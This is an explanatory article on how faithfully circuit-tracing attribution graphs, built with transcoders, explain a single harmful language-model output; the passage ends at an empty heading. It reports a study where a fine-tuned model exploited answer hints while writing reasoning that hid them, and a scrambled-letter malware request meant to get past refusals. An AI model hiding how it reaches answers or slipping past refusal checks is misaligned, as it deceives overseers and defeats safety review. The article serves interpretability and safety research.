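# How faithfully attribution graphs explain a single harmful model output

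## What circuit tracing replaces and what it keeps

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular token (a word or part of a word). It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. An analyst replaces parts of the network with a substitute that is easier to interpret, runs the substitute on the same prompt, and draws a graph of the steps that lead to the token. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed the method's present form, which they described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and tried on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

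Suppose a deployed chatbot has given a user working instructions for a poisoning, and the developer wants to know why. Using the prompt, the reply and the network's weights, the developer can pick a token in the reply and trace a graph back from it. The graph might show units for toxic substances feeding units for step-by-step instructions. However, the graph describes a substitute for the network that produced the reply. How much it explains depends on which parts of the network the analyst replaced, which they kept, and which they held fixed for this one prompt.

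### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one, the token's embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps at every token position and to which each layer adds its output. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, a layer amounts to two additions:

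h′ = h + Attn(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, Attn is the layer's attention part and MLP is its multi-layer perceptron. Because each part only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier parts. An analyst can then ask how much each part contributed.

Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head scores how well the current position matches every position up to and including it. A softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head then copies a transformed version of the content at those positions to the current position, weighted by the pattern. Researchers call the part that sets the pattern the QK circuit (for query and key) and the part that determines what the head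 copies the OV circuit (for output and value). Circuit tracing relies on the fact that this copying is linear when the attention pattern is held fixed.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a much wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width. The entries of the wide vector are the layer's neurons. Before each attention or MLP step, the network normalises the stream by dividing it by a number that depends on the stream's size.

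After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where z stands for the logits. The system then usually samples a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation, so a 400-token reply involves 400 sets of logits and 400 draws. An attribution graph can account for a token's probability, but not for which token is drawn.

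### From neurons to features

Circuit tracing replaces the MLP layers because their neurons are hard to read individually. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and changing their activity changes the model's behaviour for all of them. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

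Whatever the cause, researchers have responded by re-describing the network's activity in units that are far more numerous and far less often active. The older tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that reconstructs the activity at one place in the model as a sum of a few learned directions out of many thousands. It decomposes what a layer represents but helps much less in explaining how an MLP layer turned one representation into the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explained why in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Each of the autoencoder's units typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of a unit before the MLP on a unit after it changes with the input. An experiment on one sentence might show that a unit for Polish surnames activates some later unit, but it would not show whether English surnames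 would do the same, or whether the Polish unit has this effect in other sentences.

A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP layer itself. It receives the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output y:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of a is the activation of one feature. From here on, "feature" means such a learned unit, though much of the literature uses the word for any internal representation of a concept. A feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to a given input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output when active. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature whose strongest direct inputs were the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They interpreted it as detecting mainly Polish surnames.

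Training a transcoder minimises the squared difference between y and ŷ plus a penalty on the total activation of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token, which makes the rest readable but reduces accuracy. Part of a transcoder's reconstruction error therefore comes from researchers' choice to give up some accuracy for readability.

Transcoders make the link between two features simple. Leaving attention aside, an earlier feature contributes to a later one its own activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Of these two factors, only the activation depends on the text. Templeton et al. and Li et al. had already proposed transcoders but had not explored them. In the 2024 paper, the researchers trained them on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and added a procedure for finding circuits. It works back from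 a chosen feature and keeps the most important contributors at each step. Transcoder features seemed no less interpretable than those from a sparse autoencoder. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features.

The features of a per-layer transcoder write only to the output of their own layer. Ameisen and colleagues mostly used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One CLT feature can replace a chain of near-copies that per-layer transcoders would show across successive layers, which shortens the paths through the graph. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Their CLTs had between 300,000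 and 30 million features. In the smaller model, only about a hundred of these are active at a typical token position.

An analyst needs the model's weights and a transcoder trained for it, so outsiders cannot use the method on most commercial systems. Ready-made transcoders are available for some open models. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, a free library for the method, lists them for Gemma-2 (2B), Llama-3.2 (1B), GPT-OSS (20B), Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion.

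### The original network and its two substitutes

Circuit tracing involves three models, the last two of which are easily confused. The original network wrote the text. The replacement model is the same network with transcoder predictions substituted for the output of every MLP layer, and with no correction for their errors. It can run on any text and recomputes its attention patterns each time. But errors from earlier transcoders distort the inputs to later ones, so the errors accumulate. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in only about half of the test prompts.

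Since the goal is to understand the original model, the analyst builds a third model for the specific prompt, called the local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study that traces circuits in the Qwen-3 models, describes how. The analyst runs the original network on the prompt and compares each MLP layer's true output with the transcoder's prediction at every token position. The analyst then adds the difference to the prediction as a constant, so that the sum equals the true output. The analyst also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the same run.

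| Part | Original network | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings and unembedding | original | original | original |
| MLP layers | original | transcoder predictions | transcoder predictions plus constant errors |
| Attention patterns | vary with the text | vary with the text | constants from one prompt |
| What attention heads carry over | original | original | original |
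| Normalisation denominators | vary with the text | vary with the text | constants from one prompt |
| Output | the text under investigation | often different | identical on that prompt |

With these constants in place, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature switches on. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that takes both images and text, describes the result as a model that is linear near one input. Ameisen and colleagues compare it with a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. If the user had worded the request differently, the recorded errors and attention patterns would no longer apply, and the analyst would have to build a new local replacement model.

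The outputs therefore match exactly by construction. They would match even if the transcoder were badly trained, because the constants add back whatever it misses.

### What an attribution graph looks like

An attribution graph is a map of the linear effects inside a local replacement model. The standard example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The prompt's tokens are at the bottom of the graph, the logit for "DAG" is at the top, and between them are the active features and the error nodes that carry the constant corrections. Three main paths run upwards from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word feed features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym, and these feed both the logit and a feature that promotes "DAG". Features that respond to being inside an acronym,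 and to an acronym that has begun with N, also push the logit up. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph; Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph. Each box in the published diagram is a supernode, a group of features that the researchers treated as one unit. For instance, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts and capitalisations share a box because only the initial D matters here.

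Each edge carries a number. For a source s and a target t it is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) adds up every linear route between the two, through the residual stream and through whatever the attention heads carry across positions. To take made-up numbers, a "Digital" feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to some later feature has an edge of 2. If the later feature's other incoming edges sum to 1, its total input is 3, and the analyst can say that two thirds of it came from "Digital". Such sums are exact for the local replacement model. They are also cheap: the Qwen-3 study reports between a few seconds and a minute or two per graph, depending on the size of the model.

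The choice of starting point matters more for someone investigating a harmful output than for someone studying acronyms. By default, the *circuit-tracer* library traces back from the most likely next tokens, using as many as it needs to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to ten. If the harmful token was an unlikely sample, it may fall outside that set, and the investigator then has to specify it as the target.

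An attribution graph covers one prompt. Barez and colleagues call this approach query-level circuit discovery, as opposed to searching a whole dataset for the components behind a general capability. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the graphs to execution traces, the logs of a single run of a program, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general. A record of one run suits an inquiry into one harmful text, but it does not show whether the model would have produced the same text through the same internal steps if the request had been reworded.

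### Same output, readable steps, same steps

How far a graph explains the text depends on three separate questions. One is whether the replacement model gives the same output as the original network. The local replacement model always does on its own prompt, because added constants correct its errors, so the informative test is to run the replacement model without them.

The output can match exactly even when little of the computation is readable. If a transcoder were so poor that none of its features ever switched on, the constants would supply nearly everything the MLP layers contribute. The output would still match, but the graph would contain no features. Real transcoders fall between this and perfect reconstruction, and where they fall varies from prompt to prompt.

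Good reconstruction does not show that the substitute works in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function, one that differs from the network's on unfamiliar inputs. They call agreement in the steps of the computation mechanistic faithfulness, and they test for it by changing the activity of features and checking whether the original network responds as the graph predicts.

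## How closely transcoders reproduce the network

Researchers test a transcoder without the constants that correct its errors. They compare its predictions with the true outputs of the MLP layers, or they run the uncorrected replacement model and check whether it predicts the same next token as the original network. Published results on the second test range from agreement on half the prompts to agreement on nearly all of them. The networks, transcoders and prompts all differed, so a developer cannot assume that either figure applies to a single harmful reply.

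### What the training rewards

A CLT has an encoder for each layer of the network. At layer ℓ, Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations a(ℓ) from the residual stream x(ℓ):

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU sets an entry to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training adjusts the threshold of each feature separately. The CLT then predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

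ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

A per-layer transcoder has only the last term of this sum. The extra terms make a CLT much larger, because each layer's features need a separate decoder matrix for every layer they write to. For a 36-layer network, a set of per-layer transcoders has 36 decoder matrices and a CLT has 666.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

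L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · a_i(ℓ))

L_MSE sums the squared errors of all the layers, so it rewards accuracy throughout the network, not just at the end. Ameisen and colleagues hope this keeps the CLT's steps closer to the network's own. Layers with large outputs would dominate a plain sum of squares, so *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first rescales every layer's inputs and outputs to the same typical length.

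L_sparsity penalizes active features. In the formula, a_i(ℓ) is the activation of feature i, ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all its decoder vectors end to end, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small, and it levels off at 1 as the input grows. If c and the decoder length are both 1, an activation of 0.1 adds about 0.1λ to the penalty, an activation of 3 adds 0.995λ, and an activation of 6 adds almost exactly λ. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of features that are clearly active.

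*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses a different penalty, on total activation, to train transcoders for image-generating models. This penalty is twice as large for an activation of 6 as for an activation of 3, which tends to push strong activations below their accurate values. The CLT's formula includes decoder length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. *DifFRACT* prevents this by resetting every decoder vector to length one after each training step.

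Neither term in the training loss refers to the next token. A CLT learns to match layer outputs, and the network's predictions are expected to match as a result. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, reports that directly optimising a score of the resulting graphs gave unstable and noisy results.

### Sparsity against accuracy

Raising λ leaves fewer features active and increases the reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials at that level gave graphs they could interpret. To compare errors between layers and networks, researchers divide by how much the true outputs vary. Zhuo and colleagues use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

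FVU(ℓ) = E‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² / E‖y(ℓ) − ȳ(ℓ)‖²

Here E is an average over tokens and ȳ(ℓ) is the layer's mean output. An FVU of 0 is a perfect match, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. FVU can also exceed 1, as it did on Gemma 3 4B when Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer and made no other adjustment.

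Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5 per cent, averaged over layers, for the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, which had an L0 (features active per token) of 88. Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT had three times as many features and an L0 of 235, yet its error was higher, at 21.7 per cent.

These percentages compare squared lengths, which makes the errors look smaller than they are. If the squared error is 11.5 per cent of the squared variation in the output, the error is about 34 per cent as long as that variation, since the square root of 0.115 is 0.34. For Haiku, the same calculation gives 47 per cent.

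| Network | How the CLT selects active features | Features in total | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18-layer model | JumpReLU | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | JumpReLU | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | JumpReLU | 1.2 million | 452 | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | top 10 in each layer | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | top 360 across all layers | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

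The Qwen figures come from Zhuo and colleagues, who compared several designs on an 8-billion-parameter model that had not had chat training. Comparisons between networks are rough because the test text differs and the two groups may normalise slightly differently. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance, leaving 20 to 30 per cent unexplained, which is similar to Haiku and the better Qwen results.

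Instead of using a sparsity penalty, the TopK transcoders in the table keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. With a penalty, researchers cannot know in advance how many features will stay active. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features in their JumpReLU run, but the count stalled at 452. By the end of training, 41 per cent of the features in that run had stopped firing, compared with about 3 per cent in the TopK runs.

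Some layers are much harder to imitate than others. With ten features in every layer of the Qwen model, the error was roughly 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers and over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19. Zhuo and colleagues therefore pooled the features of all 36 layers and kept the 360 with the highest scores, regardless of layer. The CLT then used about 14 features in layer 16 and fewer than one, on average, in the last layer. Errors fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in layers 15 to 19 but rose in the last nine layers.

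The differences between layers matter more to an investigator than the small gain in the average. An overall error of 27 per cent can include errors of around 40 per cent in the middle layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that abstract features are common in the middle layers of their models, and features for particular words are more common near the input and output. If that holds for the Qwen model too, the error is largest around the depth where an investigator would look for a feature such as "this request is dangerous".

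Zhuo and colleagues also tried sharing one budget across a whole batch of tokens, which gave an error of 27.0 per cent during training. A single prompt has no batch to share the budget across, so in normal use the transcoder needs fixed thresholds, which raised the error to 29.0 per cent. An investigator who looks up a transcoder's published error should check that it was measured with the transcoder running as it would on a single prompt.

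Larger transcoders are more accurate, but the improvement is slow. With the pooled design, each doubling of the number of features cut the error by about 11 per cent, and each doubling of the number of active features cut it by about 9 per cent. Halving the error would take around 76 times as many features, if the trend held far beyond the fourfold range that Zhuo and colleagues tested.

### From layer outputs to the next token

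Reconstruction error measures how large a transcoder's mistakes are but ignores their direction. A small mistake along the direction that separates "Sure" from "Sorry" can change the reply, while a larger one in another direction may make no difference. Researchers also normally calculate it by giving the transcoder the original network's activations, so it leaves out the extra error that arises when earlier transcoders have distorted the transcoder's inputs.

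The simplest test of the output is top-1 agreement, the share of prompts on which the replacement model and the original network have the same most likely next token. It ignores the other probabilities, so the two can match on a prompt even if they disagree about every other token. They can also count as a mismatch when all their probabilities are nearly the same, if the top two tokens are almost tied.

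KL divergence compares the two sets of probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the original network's probability for token i and q_i is the replacement's. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the replacement underrates tokens that the original considers likely. Because each term carries the weight p_i, errors on rare tokens hardly register.

This is a serious weakness for anyone investigating an unusual output. Suppose the original network gives a probability of 60 per cent to a token that begins a refusal, 1 per cent to a token that begins a harmful answer, and 39 per cent to everything else. The replacement gives them 60, 0.1 and 39.9 per cent. The top token is the same, and if the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence is only about 0.014 (with natural logarithms). But the replacement gives the harmful token only a tenth of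 its original probability. If the system happened to sample that token, both measures would show a close match even though the replacement poorly reproduced the probability of the token under investigation.

A substitute with a smaller reconstruction error does not always match the network's outputs better. Shabalin and Piotrowski built one from lightly adjusted neurons that had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher reconstruction error.

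### How errors build up across layers

Errors can accumulate quickly in the uncorrected replacement model. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers. Suppose each transcoder adds one unit of new error, always in the same direction, and each layer enlarges the error it receives by 10 per cent. The total error is 1 unit after one layer, 1.1 + 1 = 2.1 after two and 3.31 after three. After 17 layers it is about 40 units, compared with 17 if no layer enlarged the error.

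The numbers are made up, and real errors partly cancel because they point in many directions. There are still good reasons to expect errors to grow somewhat. A distorted input can switch on the wrong features or shift a head's attention to the wrong token. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that they trained their CLTs only on activations from the original network. As the replacement model drifts further from those activations, the CLT receives inputs less like those it was trained on.

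Small failure rates in individual layers can add up to a large one across the model. If replacing one MLP layer left the top token unchanged 96 per cent of the time, and each layer failed independently, replacing all 17 would leave it unchanged about 50 per cent of the time (0.96¹⁷). This happens to match the agreement Ameisen and colleagues measured for the whole model, although the layers surely do not fail independently.

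Evidence from image models fits this account. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested CLTs and per-layer transcoders in a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image as a language model processes tokens. Performance stayed close to the original when the researchers replaced only late MLP layers, but deteriorated about equally with both kinds of transcoder when they replaced every layer at every position. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of replacing the early layers' work on image patches, so a longer chain of errors may not fully explain the deterioration.

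### The test behind the 50 per cent figure

Ameisen and colleagues measured top-1 agreement on short passages from the Pile, excluding its books. The Pile is a public collection of text for training language models. They used only tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, to exclude what they call "boring" tokens. Three of the five examples they print from their evaluation set read like extracts from patents. In one, the text stops after "the optical fiber 104 is optically" and the next token is "coupled".

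The test is harder than ordinary text because it leaves out confident predictions. Much of any reply consists of nearly certain tokens, such as the second half of a long word, and the replacement model probably gets most of those right. Agreement over a whole reply could be well above 50 per cent. But the tokens that decide whether a reply is harmful may be harder, because the original model may be far from certain at the point where it could either refuse or comply.

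The requirement that the model predicted the token correctly can't be applied to a chat. Passages in the Pile have a real next word to compare with the prediction, but a harmful reply has only the token the model sampled, which may not have been the most likely one.

The text also differs. The 18-layer model had no chat training, and its CLT learned from pretraining text alone. Haiku is a chat model, and Ameisen and colleagues trained its CLT on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data, which should suit conversations better. But a token late in a chat depends on the system prompt, the user's request and the reply so far. In an uncorrected replacement model, attention can bring in errors from any of those positions, so there are more possible sources of error than in a short passage.

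Instead of relying on the average, a developer with access to the network and its transcoder can run the uncorrected replacement model on the actual conversation, up to the token in question, and compare the probability it gives that token with the original network's. This comparison is directly relevant to the harmful output, though a single result is little evidence about the transcoder in general.

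### Why another study found 98.7 per cent

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*. They studied how Qwen-3 models handle memory for a chatbot that must remember facts about its user between sessions. The model has three tasks: extracting facts from a conversation (Write), deciding whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact (Manage), and answering questions from stored facts (Read). For each model, they compared the replacement with the original on 50 prompts per task and averaged the results.

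| Qwen-3 model | Public transcoder used | Top-1 agreement | Average KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | low-L0 version | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| 4 billion | standard version | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8 billion | standard version | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14 billion | low-L0 version | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

With 150 prompts per model, 98.7 per cent is 148 matches and 97.3 per cent is 146. A difference of two prompts between the models is too small to show that one transcoder is better than another.

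The prompts largely explain why these figures are so far above 50 per cent. Each one ends with the beginning of a structured answer, so the next token has to be a particular kind of content. In the Manage task, the model has to answer with one of four words: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. A replacement model can be quite inaccurate and still pick the same word as the original if the original gives that word a much higher probability than the other three. Ameisen and colleagues removed confident predictions from their test, but Mao and colleagues describe no such filter. For their graphs, Mao and colleagues used only cases that the model had handled correctly, and dropped those in which the most likely next token was punctuation.

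The transcoders differ as well. Mao and colleagues used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features in each layer, or about 4.6 million across the 28 layers of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders matched the original network's predictions better than per-layer transcoders did, so the choice of design is unlikely to explain the higher figure. The networks also differ, and no one has run both sets of prompts through both networks.

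More basically, Mao and colleagues do not say whether they left out the error constants in this test, or whether they held attention fixed. With every constant in place, the two models should agree completely apart from rounding, so a score just short of 100 per cent does not show which setup they used. The result would be impressive for these prompts if the error constants were left out, but it would be almost no evidence of how well the transcoders work if those constants were included.

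Even on the more favourable reading, the KL figures leave out unlikely tokens. Mao and colleagues calculated them over the 100 highest-scoring tokens, so a harmful token ranked 101st would not count.

### Unfamiliar prompts

A transcoder is most accurate on text like its training data, but people who try to get harmful output from a chatbot often write unusual text. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Haiku for malware, writing the request with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refuses. Almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the features behind the refusal back to the words that activated them. This did not surprise them, because the prompt is so unlike typical ones.

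A CLT can also reproduce the network poorly on a harmful request in plain English if the subject is rare. Training minimises the average error over billions of tokens, about 3 billion for the largest CLT of the 18-layer model and 16 billion for Haiku's. If a certain toxin comes up once in ten million tokens, even a complete failure on it would change the average by only about one part in ten million, so training puts little pressure on the CLT to give the toxin its own feature. Ameisen and colleagues say that their CLTs are too small to have a feature for every concept the network may represent.

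Zhuo and colleagues drop any token whose activations are more than 20 times as long as the batch average, in both training and testing. Nearly all of these are the first token of a sequence. The published error therefore excludes them, but a graph of a real conversation has to include its first token, even if the transcoder reproduces it poorly.

### Transcoders trained on an earlier version of the network

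A transcoder imitates the MLP layers of one checkpoint, which is a particular set of the model's weights. Companies keep training their models after the first version to make them follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. A transcoder made before that training imitates MLP layers that have since changed.

Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, created this mismatch deliberately. They used reinforcement learning to teach Gemma 3 1B IT, a small chat model, to exploit hints about the answer in multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuned model answered 98 per cent of questions correctly with hints and 38 per cent without, and it wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. They then applied CLTs trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one. These CLTs came from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection from Google DeepMind. Where the CLTs failed to reconstruct the new activations,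 Singhal and Kumar concluded that fine-tuning had added new computation.

The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two CLT features were also active on every test prompt in the fine-tuned model and on none in the original, so they may account for part of the hidden behaviour. But the change specific to hints was only about a tenth of the total change from fine-tuning, and the CLTs could not distinguish the use of a hint from harmless changes in answer format.

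Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of extra reconstruction error was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong (correlation 0.971). They take this as proof that the model conceals hints in the same way whatever they contain. However, if most of the extra error comes from changes in format, right and wrong hints would produce similar patterns anyway, so the high correlation is weak evidence of concealment.

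A developer who used an outdated transcoder after an incident would face the same ambiguity. Large errors in a few layers might show where fine-tuning had changed the network, but not whether the change was related to the harmful reply. The developer could not detect the problem from the local replacement model's output, which matches the network's by construction. They would have to check the size of the errors, ideally against those for ordinary conversations with the same checkpoint. If the errors are large on ordinary conversations too, an outdated transcoder is a likely cause, but if they are large only on the harmful one, the prompt is probably outside what the transcoder has learned.

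Training a new transcoder for each checkpoint would avoid the problem but would take a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes about 210 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. They estimate about 3,840 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, using a CLT with 5 million features and more training data.

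### Which networks outsiders can examine

Recent tests have covered several of the open models for which the *circuit-tracer* library lists transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski evaluated 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Zhuo and colleagues have released the weights of their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base. Their training text included examples of instruction-following and reasoning, but the activations came from the base model. Applying the CLT to a chat version of Qwen would therefore create the checkpoint mismatch that Singhal and Kumar studied, even if the prompts resembled the training text.

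Little evidence has been published for commercial models. Draye and colleagues note that companies such as Anthropic do not release the software they use to train CLTs. The main figure for a commercial model is the 21.7 per cent error for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from March 2025. It cannot be used to estimate the error for the much more capable models released in 2026, because reconstruction error depends on the network, the size of its transcoder and the text. An outside investigator given an attribution graph of a harmful reply from one of those models would need the developer to supply the transcoder's error on that conversation and confirm which checkpoint the transcoder was trained on.

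## Error nodes and the scores that count them

An attribution graph of a harmful reply includes the transcoder's errors on that conversation as nodes, one for every layer and token position. Like a feature, an error node can raise or lower the harmful token's logit, but analysts can't interpret it or trace it further back. Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Readers can easily mistake either score for the percentage of the output that the graph explains.

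### Adding the errors back

The constant that the analyst adds at layer ℓ and token position c is the MLP's true output y(ℓ,c) minus the transcoder's prediction ŷ(ℓ,c):

e(ℓ,c) = y(ℓ,c) − ŷ(ℓ,c)

The local replacement model uses ŷ(ℓ,c) + e(ℓ,c) as the layer's output, which is just y(ℓ,c) again.

The two models produce the same output at every layer. Both start from the same embeddings, with attention and normalisation fixed at the original network's values, so the first MLP layer receives the same input in both. The transcoder therefore makes the same prediction as when the analyst recorded the error, and adding the error gives the true output. The next layer then receives the same input as in the original network, and the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the logits.

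This argument holds for any transcoder, good or bad. Suppose a layer's true output is (3, 1). A good transcoder might predict (2.8, 1.1), leaving an error of (0.2, −0.1). An untrained one might predict (−5, 7), leaving an error of (8, −6). In both cases, the prediction plus the error is (3, 1), so every later layer computes the same result. A perfect match confirms that the software did its arithmetic correctly, but it is no evidence that the transcoder captured anything about the network.

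The local replacement model also stops matching the original network as soon as the analyst changes something. If the analyst switches off a feature, later MLP layers in the original network receive different inputs, and the transcoder's errors on those inputs would be different too. The local replacement model keeps the old errors. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured how much this affects predictions from graphs built with sparse autoencoders. Even with exact values for all the downstream effects, predictions that used the errors from before the intervention were off by an average of 0.269 logits.

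### Why error nodes have no inputs

The edge from a feature s to a later feature t is the source's activation times a weight. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it for a CLT as

A(s→t) = a(s) × Σ_ℓ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) n(t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s, d(s,ℓ) is the decoder vector that s adds to the MLP output of layer ℓ, and n(t) is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term.

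The matrix J(ℓ) describes how a vector changes as it travels through the residual stream from the source's position to the target's, summed over all possible routes. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged (apart from the fixed normalisation), and a step through an attention head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the head's attention weight on the position it reads from. Suppose a feature with activation 2 reaches a later one only through a head whose attention weight on the first feature's position is 0.3. If the vector the head carries has a dot product of 5 with the target's encoder vector before this weighting, the edge weight is 2 × 0.3 × 5 = 3.

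The edge from an error node r has the same form, with the recorded error in place of the decoder vectors:

A(r→t) = e(r)ᵀ J n(t)

Edges from prompt tokens use the token's embedding instead. When the target is a logit, a direction from the unembedding matrix replaces n(t). The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so an analyst can see exactly how much of that input came from errors.

Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". An edge into a node measures how much the node's input would change if the source changed. An error node holds a recorded constant that doesn't change with the features, so every edge into it would be zero.

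The part of the MLP's output that the transcoder misses has causes in the original network. The true output and the transcoder's prediction both depend on the residual stream, so the difference between them does too. If the user had asked about a different poison, the errors would have been different. An error node on the name of the poison might carry much of what the network has learned about it, but the graph doesn't show where that information came from.

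A 36-layer network has 18,000 error nodes on a 500-token conversation, one for each layer at each token. Each node contains everything the transcoder missed at that layer and token, which could be one important concept or many small inaccuracies. According to its PyPI page, the *circuit-tracer* library calculates the direct effect of every error node on each feature and logit. An investigator can therefore find the layers and words where the largest unexplained effects enter the graph. Large errors on the name of a poison are more worrying than large errors on a comma, even when the investigator doesn't know what the errors contain.

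### A refusal that could not be traced

In the clearest published case of error nodes hiding the part of the computation that matters, a user sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for a malicious macro, a small program that runs inside office documents. Features related to refusal were active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace them back to the request because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

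The graph leaves open at least three explanations. Haiku may have unscrambled the words and recognised a request for malware. It may have reacted to the scrambling itself, since people with harmless requests seldom write that way. Or the few words still legible may have been enough to trigger the refusal. A developer would want to know which is right, because a model that refuses any scrambled text would also turn away harmless users, and might not refuse the same request disguised another way.

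After an incident, the developer is more likely to face the opposite case, in which the model complied with a disguised request. If error nodes again covered the disguised words, the graph would not show whether the model had failed to detect the danger or had detected it and complied anyway. The first problem might require training on disguised requests, while the second would point to a weakness in the model's refusal mechanism.

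This is an extreme case. Ameisen and colleagues found informative mechanisms in their other examples despite the error nodes. But they chose those examples as case studies, so we can't use them to estimate how often error nodes would obscure the mechanism behind a harmful reply.

### What the errors contain

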